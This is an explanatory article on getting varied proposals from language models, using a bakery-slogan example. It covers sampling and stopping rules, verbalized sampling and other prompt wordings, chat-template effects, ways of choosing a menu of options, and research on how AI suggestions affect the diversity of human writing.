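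Recent evidence favors a simpler kind of dependence, in which the model sees its earlier answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compares independent draws with two alternatives: asking for n answers in a single pass, and asking for one at a time while showing the model everything it has produced. With equal budgets, both alternatives gave more diverse answers than independent draws, at comparable quality. The paper measured diversity in wording and in the steps of a calculation, so the result may not carry over to slogans.

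Seeing earlier answers can also make a model's later answers more like them. Deng and colleagues call this fixation. If the first fitness product is a smart device that tracks progress, many of the later ones may combine sensors and feedback too. A model that has just written "Baked fresh every morning" will probably avoid repeating it but may keep writing about freshness.

### When to stop drawing

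The baker doesn't know her model's probabilities, but she can estimate the chance that the next slogan will carry a new message. She divides the number of messages that have appeared exactly once by the number of slogans drawn. The statistician I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If only one message has appeared exactly once in 50 slogans, the chance is about 2 percent, and eight more slogans would bring a new message about 15 percent of the time. If twelve messages have appeared exactly once, the chance is 24 percent, and eight more slogans should add one or two new messages.

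A baker who counts phrasings instead of messages may find that nearly all 50 slogans appear only once, in which case more draws are still worth reading.

The rule applies only to the settings she used. If a cutoff has removed the rare messages, the rule will correctly indicate that she should stop, even though the model could produce more messages at other settings. So it makes sense to loosen top-p and min-p before drawing more, and then to try a higher temperature as long as the text still reads well. In the five-message example, eight draws at a temperature of 2 produce as many different messages as about 39 draws at 1. Sorting two samples by hand will show whether a higher temperature only changes the wording.

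Some providers don't let users change these settings. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model with no temperature setting, so a user can change only the number of draws and the wording of the request.

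## Prompting for different proposals

Anyone can reword a request, even in a product that hides its sampling settings. A baker who wants eight slogans can ask for one slogan eight times or for all eight in a single reply.

### Eight requests or one

When a model writes several proposals in one reply, the probability of each new token depends partly on the proposals already written. Proposals from separate requests don't affect one another, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that raising the temperature doesn't change this.

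The five-message model from the previous section opens with freshness 92 percent of the time and with each of four other messages 2 percent of the time. If the first slogan is about freshness, a separate second request has an 8 percent chance of bringing a new message. Suppose that, within one reply, a slogan about freshness cuts the weight on freshness to a tenth, from 92 to 9.2. The other four messages keep a combined weight of 8, so the chance of a new message rises to 47 percent. The factor of ten is invented, and a model can instead fixate on its first idea, as Deng and colleagues found with fitness products.

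Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers at once gave more diverse sets than asking for one or two at a time. They then had 18 open-weight models list as many valid answers as possible to NoveltyBench requests, up to 50 per request. A model picked at random for each request gave about 28 distinct answers out of 50, according to NoveltyBench's classifier. In NoveltyBench's own test, where every answer came from a separate request, GPT-4o gave fewer than 3 out of 10. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the gap is large. The best single model on requests from real users, a very small OLMo model, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10.

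In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (early 2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch tried to get more varied ideas from GPT-4 by changing the prompt. They asked it for new products for college students priced under $50. Its ideas were less varied than those from groups of people, but one prompt nearly closed the gap. That prompt had the model list short titles, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more different, and only then write descriptions. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the exact scores are out of date. Deng and colleagues later tested GPT-4o with plainer requests and still found its ideas less varied than people's. Some newer methods also draft a list before writing anything out.

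### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling is a list request that also asks the model to write a probability next to each proposal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with a ready-made prompt that works as follows.

1. A standing instruction tells the model to answer every request with five possible responses, each in its own labeled section with a text and a numeric probability.
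2. The same instruction tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. In the low-probability variant, it asks instead for unlikely responses from the distribution's tails, each with a stated probability below 0.10.
3. The user adds an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.
4. A user who needs more than five responses sends the request again, because quality falls if one reply has to hold too many.

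One of the two extended versions has the model reason step by step before it writes the list, and the other continues the conversation by asking for five more.

The argument for the method starts from a model so collapsed that it always gives its most probable reply. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee brought the same joke five times. If the user asks for five jokes in one request, the most probable reply is a list, which is unlikely to repeat one joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that if the user also asks for each joke's probability, the most probable reply approximates the distribution of jokes that the base model learned.

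They tested this on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The creative tasks were continuing poems and writing stories and jokes. Every method produced 30 texts for each prompt, either through 30 separate requests or through six replies with five texts each. The diversity score in the table is the average cosine distance between texts, as a percentage.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
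|---|---|---|---|
| One text per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One text per request, after step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| One text at a time in a single conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, continued conversation | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

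Verbalized sampling raised diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with separate requests for single texts, but by only 1.06 to 1.20 times compared with a plain list of five. Asking for a list accounted for 59 to 89 percent of the improvement, depending on the task.

Thirty texts make 435 pairs, and only 60 of those pairs come from the same reply. If the score covers all pairs, it mostly compares texts from separate replies, and the model wrote each reply without seeing the others. Lists must therefore also make separate replies less alike, probably because the third or fourth item in a list is less typical than a single answer.

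Human ratings were more favorable to the probabilities than the embedding results were. For each task, 30 people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per request | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

On stories, the raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list, although the embedding score had risen by a third, but adding probabilities did help. On jokes, nearly all the benefit came from the list. The differences can matter to someone choosing among the proposals. Single requests for a story that begins "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who has left her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing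 mid-song.

### What it costs and where else it helps

Zhang, Yu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the quality of the creative texts. Standard verbalized sampling lowered scores by about 4 points in two smaller models and about 3 points in two larger ones, compared with single requests. The version with reasoning left scores almost unchanged in the smaller models and raised them slightly in the larger ones. A small loss in average quality may not matter to someone who keeps only the best proposal. However, the judge was a language model and may give higher scores to conventional text.

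Diversity is easier to measure when the correct answers form a known list. The paper used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 responses per method. Separate requests covered 10 percent of the correct answers, a plain list 64 percent and verbalized sampling 67 percent. The share of responses that were correct was 100 percent with separate requests and 96 percent with each of the other two methods.

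Verbalized sampling also helped when models wrote training data. Smaller models trained on 1,000 math questions produced this way averaged 36.1 percent on three math benchmarks, against 34.3 percent with questions from plain lists and 30.6 percent with questions requested one at a time. Without this extra training they scored 32.8 percent, so the repetitive questions requested one at a time made them worse. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method brought the amounts that models "donated" closer to what people had given.

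Later work by other teams gives mixed support. *PopGen* (2026) used verbalized sampling to invent varied behaviors for simulated partners, with which AI agents can practice cooperating. Every version of the method again increased diversity. But continuing the conversation produced better and less diverse answers than the standard version, because later answers stayed close to themes from earlier ones. In the original tests, continuing the conversation had been slightly more diverse. With a stronger model, the continued conversation gained quality and lost a little diversity, while generating more candidates than needed at once and merging them gained on both.

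Liu and colleagues are more critical of verbalized sampling, which in their comparison did about as well as a plain request to list all answers, or worse. Their measure combines quality with the number of distinct answers. They tested open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues report larger gains for more capable models, so both groups could be right. The safest reading is that asking for a list matters most, and that asking for probabilities sometimes adds a modest gain, which a user would have to check for the task at hand.

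### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

In the coffee example, the model gave its five jokes probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These can't be its chances of telling each joke when asked for just one, because five single requests had all produced the same joke, which wasn't among these five. The numbers seem to be the model's estimates of how common each joke is.

For some subjects, that description is good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, averaged ten trials, and compared the result with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The KL divergence between the two was 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. When asked for one state at a time, a model answered California 95 percent of the time and Texas nearly all the rest.

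States are a favorable case because the list is short, closed and familiar. As *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, the paper's further checks also used closed lists, such as countries and programming languages. Slogans have no reference frequencies to compare with. *Hearsay or Fact?* also notes that models often state too much confidence in their answers. When models spread probabilities that sum to 1 over several candidates, the stated probabilities matched the outcomes better on several sets of questions with fixed answers, but worse for one small model on olympiad math.

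*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities models stated with the frequencies from repeated draws and found the stated ones unreliable overall. Repeated draws were more accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.4-nano was less overconfident when it stated a probability. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) attributes the general weakness to training, because neither pretraining nor post-training rewards a model for making its outputs as random as a request specifies. Fine-tuning 12 models on simple mathematical distributions cut their sampling error by a median factor of two to four.

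The low-probability variant doesn't need accurate numbers. Nearly any particular story has a probability far below 0.10, so the limit, read literally, excludes almost nothing. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became more diverse on all three creative tasks as Zhang, Yu and colleagues lowered the limit in the prompt from 1 to 0.001. The limit seems to work as a cue for unusual answers.

The baker can conclude little more than that a slogan marked 0.02 is probably less typical than one marked 0.30. To find out how often her model would actually write about price, she has to draw slogans one at a time and count the ones about price.

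### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

A reworded request can also increase variety without a list. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with six wordings, all fixed in advance.

- "Write a metaphor about" the topic, as the baseline
- the same request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain
- a persona, in which the model is a poet known for startling imagery
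- a request to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

The researchers sent each wording 50 times to 15 models for 12 topics, for a total of 54,000 responses. All five rewordings raised average diversity within each model and in the pool of all models, on all three embedding measures. The poet persona did best. They also had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 responses per topic by core idea for the baseline, the poet and the request to avoid the usual answer, and did this twice with different samples.

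| Measure | Baseline | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Average dissimilarity, all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Responses that express the most common idea | 39% | 18% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

Effective rank, the entropy-based count of directions in which the embeddings spread, nearly tripled (a gain of 1.46 bits). The effective number of ideas rose by a fifth (0.26 bits), and that change was not statistically significant.

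The two measures disagree partly because effective rank ignores how far apart the responses are. It subtracts the average response and then counts the directions in which responses differ, however small the differences. Time metaphors, for example, ranked as the least diverse of the 12 topics by average similarity within a model, but among the most diverse by effective rank, because small variations on the river metaphor pointed in many directions. A hundred differently worded sentences about a river can have a high effective rank but contain only one idea. The poet persona's gain didn't come from longer answers, since its answers were about a quarter shorter.

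The idea count errs in the other direction because it leaves out rare ideas. The share of leftover responses grew from 20 percent at baseline to between 39 and 45 percent under the two rewordings. If each leftover response contained a different idea, the effective number would rise from about 8 to about 20. If the leftovers were only odd phrasings that the labeler couldn't place, the gain could be close to zero. With only 12 topics, a moderate improvement would also fail to reach statistical significance.

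For someone choosing among proposals, the labels are a better guide than the effective rank, because people choose between ideas, not between directions in an embedding. The most useful row is the share of the most common idea. In eight draws from the pool, about three baseline metaphors would share that idea, compared with only one or two from the poet persona. Part of that drop could come from the labeler failing to recognize the idea in stranger prose, but the share also fell from 48 to 34 percent among the responses it could classify. So the persona probably reduces repetition, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

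Nobody rated the quality of these metaphors, and a request to be startling may well produce bad ones. The wording also didn't increase the average dissimilarity between different models' typical answers, and the poet raised it on only one of the 12 topics. NoveltyBench had earlier found that a standing instruction to be novel barely increased the number of distinct answers its classifier counted, which fits the small change in labeled ideas.

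### What the chat template does

Developers fine-tune chatbots on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message starts and where the assistant's reply begins. The software then wraps each new request in the same template, which the user doesn't see.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with the bare instruction on five open-weight models and nine tasks, including explaining things simply, finishing stories and recommending books. The bare instruction gave more diverse outputs in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, it doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. When asked 1,024 times for a random news item, one model wrote mostly science stories with the template, but also wrote about sports, health and politics with the bare instruction.

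When Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless strings, and then with plain words for the two speakers, replies were still less diverse than with the bare instruction, so the markers aren't the only cause. Any sign of a conversation seems to trigger habits the model learned from conversations. The template also concentrated the probabilities of the first tokens, so replies narrowed early, and it weakened the effect of raising the temperature.

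Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results. In a test with a small Llama model, it raised the diversity of stories from writing prompts only from 0.329 to 0.343, while the bare instruction scored 0.477. For travel recommendations, asking for creativity produced more diversity than the bare instruction, but for book recommendations it cut diversity to less than half of the template's usual level.

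Dropping the template adds variety, but that variety can be of little use to a person choosing from a menu. Yun and colleagues drew up to 32 responses per question and had a reward model, a program trained to score answers, pick the best. The best response with the template beat the best response without it at every number of draws. Dropping the template also cut the same model's score on grade-school math from 39 to 24 percent, though it nearly doubled the score on programming problems. A baker who removed the template from an open model could get a more varied set of slogans, but the best one might be worse than the best one written with the template.

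Yun and colleagues avoided most of this tradeoff in one version of the model by fine-tuning it on the same conversations with all the formatting removed. Its responses were about as diverse as those to the bare instruction, and its best responses were better than those of the model trained and used with the template. But only someone who trains a model can make that change, and users of a commercial chatbot usually can't remove its template either.

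### Can prompting undo the collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether a user can recover the variety that post-training removed. *Artificial Hivemind* originally concluded that developers must change the training, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* locates the loss in the model's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues and the verbalized sampling team think prompting can restore a good deal of the variety. The two sides changed different things and used different measures.

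| Work | Change at inference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Min-p sampling at temperature 2 | Share of answer pairs with a similarity above 0.8 | Still 61% |
| *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* | Reasoning switched off | Average embedding distance | Little or no recovery on most tasks |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Verbalized sampling | Average embedding distance, compared with the base model | 67% of the base model's level, against 24% for single requests |
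| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Verbalized sampling | Share of known correct answers found | 67%, against 10% for single requests |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Poet persona | Effective rank | 43.7 to 120.2 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Poet persona | Effective number of labeled ideas | 3.34 to 3.99, not significant |

Both pessimistic results come from experiments that asked for one answer at a time. They are evidence about min-p and about skipping the reasoning, and don't show what asking for a list would do. The loss could also be in the weights and prompting could still recover some of it, because the same weights give different probabilities after a different request.

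The 67 percent figure comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models based on Llama 3.1 70B, for which every stage of post-training is available. On the poem task, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training, while with verbalized sampling it stayed near 30 throughout. This is good evidence that the later stages hide variety that a prompt can still bring out. But verbalized sampling never matched the base model's score, and that score, which is based on embedding distance, also counts the base model's incoherent poems as variety.

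*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) suggests that prompting can't recover some of the loss. It restores the pretrained weights in some layers of a post-trained model. Given the same verbalized sampling prompt, the restored models found more of the correct answers to open-ended questions than the ordinary post-trained models, with high precision in all three model families. The benefits of changing the weights and the prompt therefore add to each other.

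Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a weaker version of the pessimistic claim, that variety shouldn't depend on users knowing the right words. They reply that a provider can rewrite prompts inside the product without any effort from the user. That is true, but the provider would also need to know that the rewritten prompts keep the answers good, and their experiment didn't test this.

The evidence for recovery is strongest where the correct answers can be counted. There, the share of correct answers found rose from 10 to 67 percent, a gain that doesn't depend on embeddings, and a plain list achieves almost all of it. For open-ended writing, the best evidence is human ratings of poems, stories and jokes. These favor lists with probabilities, but they measure dissimilarity, not the number of ideas. The baker can count the ideas in her slogans herself. She asks for 40 slogans one at a time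 and 40 more in five lists of eight, adding to each list request that every slogan should give customers a different reason to buy. Then she shuffles all 80, sorts them by message without looking at which request they came from, and counts the different messages each method produced.

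## Choosing which proposals to show

Better prompts and more draws give the baker a long list of slogans, and she probably won't want to read them all. Suppose she has 40 and wants a menu of five. The usual way to choose the five has four steps.

1. Generate many more proposals than the person will see.
2. Drop those that fall below a quality floor.
3. Sort the rest into groups, using the rule for what counts as the same option.
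4. Show the best proposal from each group.

| Message | Generated | Above the floor | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Family | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Price | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ingredients | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Opening hours | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 31 | 5 |

The floor removes nine slogans that name the wrong town, make a false claim or don't fit on her sign. Five slogans drawn at random from the original 40 would contain 2.63 different messages on average, so her choice of message could decide at most about 1.4 bits. The filtered menu has all five messages, so her choice could decide up to 2.32 bits. The five highest-rated slogans could easily all be about freshness, since 19 of the 31 remaining candidates are.

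Some programs skip the grouping. *G2* (2025), a method that steers a model away from its earlier answers, selects a small, varied sample of those answers. It starts with one and repeatedly adds the answer least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. On a list of slogans, this procedure would pick garbled ones first because they resemble nothing else, so the quality floor has to be applied before selection begins.

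A language model can also choose which proposals to show, but someone should check that it returns as many as requested. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of picking k written opinions to represent a larger set. GPT-4.1-mini sometimes returned fewer than k, especially when k was between 10 and 20, and rewording the prompt didn't help.

### Determinantal point processes

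A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. Odile Macchi introduced it in 1975 to model beams of fermions (particles such as electrons). *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) describes a form that handles quality and similarity separately, then combines them.

1. Give every proposal a quality score and every pair a similarity, with 1 for a proposal and itself.
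2. Take one possible menu, square its quality scores and multiply them together.
3. Compute the determinant of the menu's similarity table.
4. Multiply the two results. The probability of getting that menu is proportional to this product.

The determinant is 1 when the proposals have nothing in common and 0 when two of them are identical. For two proposals with similarity s, it is 1 − s². With the made-up similarities from earlier sections (0.9 for slogans with the same message, 0.1 for slogans with different messages), the determinant is 0.19 for two freshness slogans and 0.99 for a freshness slogan and a family slogan. It is 0.92 for a menu with one slogan for each of the five messages, and 0.00046 for five freshness slogans.

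A program can either draw a menu at random from this distribution or look for the menu with the highest score, and the results can be very different. Suppose the 31 surviving slogans are equally good, which gives 169,911 possible menus of five. A random draw from the distribution contains 3.66 different messages on average, compared with 2.57 if every menu is equally likely, but it contains all five only 10 percent of the time. Only 684 menus have all five messages, while 17,244 have four, so a draw is more likely to have four messages than five even though each four-message menu is only about a fifth as likely to be drawn as a five-message one.

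The highest-scoring menu in this example always has five messages. A computer can check 169,911 menus quickly, but longer lists need a faster method. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) uses a greedy method that builds the set one item at a time until it reaches a fixed size. It also adds a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much quality counts relative to diversity.

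That balance needs attention even without the extra setting, because it depends on the scale of the quality scores. In the bakery example, a second freshness slogan replaces the one about opening hours only if its quality score is more than 2.26 times as high. If the baker rates slogans from 1 to 10, a freshness slogan rated 10 replaces an opening-hours slogan rated 4, but one rated 9 does not. If she rates them from 101 to 110, a second freshness slogan can never score high enough to replace the opening-hours one.

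### The menu with the highest expected best value

The determinant measures how much the proposals differ, but not whether anyone cares about the differences. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) consider what the person might want and value a menu by the expected value of its best item to that person, much as David Kreps valued a set of options.

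1. List the possible tastes and estimate the probability of each.
2. Score every proposal under every taste.
3. To value a menu, take its best score under each taste and average these scores, weighted by the probabilities.
4. To build a menu, start with the proposal that has the highest average score, then keep adding whichever proposal raises the menu's value most.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with four laptops. Two are extremes, each scoring 1 on either battery life or speed and 0.05 on the other. The other two are compromises, each scoring 0.6 on one feature and 0.5 on the other. The buyer is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about speed or a traveling executive who cares only about battery life. The compromises have the highest average scores, but a menu of those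 two is worth only 0.6. The greedy method starts with a compromise, adds an extreme and reaches 0.8. The best menu is the two extremes, worth 1.0, because it includes an ideal laptop for either buyer.

The greedy method can miss the best menu, but if people reliably choose what they like best, it always reaches at least 75 percent of the best possible value for a menu of two and at least 63 percent for a menu of any length.

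Viappiani and Boutilier also proved that the best menu is the most informative question, measured by how much the answer improves the next recommendation. A program therefore doesn't have to choose between showing good options and showing options that reveal the person's taste. For any set of options used as a question, the best recommendations after each possible answer form a new menu. A person who picks freely from that menu does at least as well as one who answers the question and accepts the recommendation, so no question can be worth more than the best menu. The result also holds if people err at a fixed small rate, as long as the menu can have fewer options than the limit. It holds approximately if they err more often when options are close in value.

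This method and the determinant can lead to different menus. Suppose a menu has room for two slogans. The baker has a 45 percent chance of wanting a plain slogan about freshness, a 45 percent chance of wanting a funny one about freshness and a 10 percent chance of wanting one about the family. The right slogan is worth 10 to her, one with the right message in the wrong tone is worth 6, and one with the wrong message is worth 0. A menu with a plain and a funny freshness slogan is worth 9.0 on average, while a menu with a plain freshness slogan and a family slogan is worth 8.2. A determinant that measured similarity by message would favor the second menu.

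The weak point is the list of tastes, because someone has to supply the probabilities and a taste missing from the list has no influence on the menu. Viappiani and Boutilier also acknowledge that people often form their preferences while they choose, in which case there is no fixed taste to estimate.

### What the filter decides for the person

Picking one of 40 slogans can decide up to 5.32 bits, and picking one of five can decide up to 2.32. The filter decides the other 3 bits. A baker who cares only about the message loses nothing, because every message survived, but one who cares about phrasing can't choose which of the 19 freshness slogans represents the group. If the floor had removed both slogans about opening hours, the baker wouldn't know that the model had suggested them.

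The wider menu is still usually better, since most people would otherwise read the first few outputs and ignore the rest. But if a language model rates the slogans within each group, its preferences partly determine which ones are shown. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when agents based on language models choose for them, in tasks such as deciding which of two Facebook pages a person would rather follow.

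The baker can keep more of the decision in three ways. She can limit the floor to faults she would certainly reject and judge matters of taste herself from the menu. She can read the nine discarded slogans, which takes a minute, to check whether the floor removed anything she wanted. She can also ask for a two-step menu, in which she picks a message from the five slogans and then sees the rest of that group. If she picks freshness, she reads 23 slogans instead of 31 and chooses the phrasing herself.

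### Pooling several models

The 40 slogans can come from more than one model. Answers from different developers' models tend to be less alike than answers from a single model, so a mixed pool of the same size should contain more different messages. Suppose one model writes about freshness 80 percent of the time and the family 14 percent, another writes about freshness 80 percent of the time and price 14 percent, and each writes about each of its other three messages 2 percent of the time. Forty slogans from either model contain 3.66 different messages on average, while a mix of 20 from each contains 4.04.

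Liu and colleagues tested real models with a fixed number of answers per request, comparing the best overall model, an even split between the best two, and whichever model did best on each request. Choosing the model per request added little on simple questions, where a single model already covered nearly all the good answers, but much more on open-ended ones. The per-request results are a best case, because the researchers knew which model had done best on each request, while a user would have to guess.

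*LLMartini* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing and combining outputs from several models, reports that users first skim the outputs' overall structure, then look for similarities and differences, and in many cases merge parts of several outputs instead of picking one. Users particularly value content they didn't expect. For questions with fixed answers, they need only one or two models to check a result.

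A person can decide more by merging proposals than by picking one. If the openings and endings of five slogans can be combined freely, the baker can make 25 slogans, and choosing one decides up to 4.64 bits.

### How long the menu should be

Each added proposal takes time to read, and researchers disagree about whether long menus also leave people less satisfied. In the best-known study, grocery shoppers who saw 24 jams were less likely to buy and less satisfied with their purchases than those who saw 6. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. They found that having more options had virtually no effect on average, but results varied a lot, and people in some experiments did better with more options. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads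 to Choice Overload*, found a significant overload effect after accounting for differences in conditions between studies.

These results are compatible if overload happens only in some situations. But neither analysis gives the number of options at which overload begins, and most of the evidence is about products. A slogan takes about as long to read as a jam label, but short stories take much longer, so choosing among five of them may be more tiring than choosing among 24 jams.

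Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, tried to explain the effect with information theory. They equate satisfaction with log2 of the number of options, minus the entropy of the person's own choice probabilities. If all options are equally popular across people, this is also the number of bits the person decides. Satisfaction peaks at six options in their example, but they chose the probabilities and the peak's location for illustration, so six isn't a recommendation.

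Someone who reads only the first six of 24 proposals and takes the best contributes at most log2 6, or 2.58 bits, to the choice, and the order of the list determines the rest. Viappiani and Boutilier also note that adding a proposal nobody would prefer can make a menu worse if people make mistakes when choosing. The baker should therefore stop at one slogan per message, unless she also cares about tone or phrasing.

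### What happens when people use AI options

Experiments with writers show that AI ideas can make stories more alike, a drawback that no single writer would notice. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group wrote without help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how closely each story resembled the average of the others in its group. The table shows the changes compared with writing without help.

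| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (such as fit for the audience) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Access to five ideas improved the ratings more than access to one, but the stories were about equally alike in both groups. The 0.15-point difference in similarity is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. One reason may be that writers in the five-idea group requested only 2.55 ideas on average. Another is that the ideas probably varied little.

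The increases in similarity are about 1 percent of the average score, which is about 90. Doshi and Hauser describe them as 10.7 and 8.9 percent because they divide by the range of scores among unaided stories instead.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, used personas to make the ideas more varied. They sent GPT-4 one of the original requests 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91. Then they had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each of ten invented personas, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83. Writers who asked for ideas got random ones from this pool of 300.

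Stories written with the varied pool were slightly less alike than unaided ones, by 0.49 points for one idea and 0.36 for up to five, but neither difference was statistically significant. A second analysis, which compared stories pair by pair, found a significant drop in similarity for one idea, but a more conservative version did not. With only 97 stories, the experiment can't show that varied ideas make stories more diverse. Its margin of error is about one point either way, so an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's 0.87 is unlikely. However, Wan and Kalman had no group that received the uniform ideas, so their comparison runs across two experiments with different participants. They also leave open whether varied ideas improve the ratings as much as uniform ones.

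Their experiment mostly varied the ideas between writers, not the choice each writer had. The distinction matters for filters. If a hundred bakers use the same program and it always returns the highest-scoring menu, they all see the same five slogans, and the town ends up with at most five. Random draws from a determinantal point process would give each baker a somewhat less varied menu but the town more slogans.

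The stage at which people use AI may also matter. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. AI ideas made the collection of metaphors less diverse, while AI refinement preserved its diversity. In advertising, however, Wan and Kalman cite a 2024 study by Chen and Chan in which ad copy became 60 percent more similar when AI wrote it for people and 32 percent more similar even when AI only reviewed it.

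Not every experiment finds a loss of diversity. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of people, AI systems, or both over repeated rounds of story writing. The mixed networks started with about as little diversity as the human ones and finished with the most. By contrast, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that AI-only chains of writers earned higher creativity ratings than human-only chains (5.10 against 4.35) but produced stories that were much more alike. The two studies organized the writing differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

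### Asking the same person again

Even a well-chosen menu gives the baker little control if she clicks without thinking. The earlier test, in which a group of bakers each picked twice from a reordered menu, also works on one person. Someone can reshuffle the five slogans a week later and ask her to pick again. The test follows from the same formula for the mutual information between preference and pick.

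Reshuffling is essential because a person who always clicks the top slogan would otherwise make the same pick again. Replacing the slogan she chose with another from the same group, if there is one, also helps because she can't rely on recognizing the sentence. If she then picks a different message, she may have been choosing by phrasing, and the grouping rule needs to change.

One repeat isn't enough, because someone clicking at random would pick the same message again 20 percent of the time. They would pick the same message from three menus in a row only 4 percent of the time. With many menus, the match rate can be used to estimate how many bits she decides. The table uses one of Viappiani and Boutilier's models of error, in which a person picks the option they want with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It also assumes that she is equally likely to want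 each of the five messages and that her errors in the two rounds are independent.

| Picks that match | Chance of picking the wanted message | Bits she decides, out of 2.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.32 |
| 81% | 90% | 1.65 |
| 65% | 80% | 1.20 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

A baker who picks the same message two times out of three is therefore deciding only about half of what the menu allows. She may not have been paying attention, or she may have changed her mind about what her customers want, so it is worth asking her about the mismatches before drawing a conclusion.
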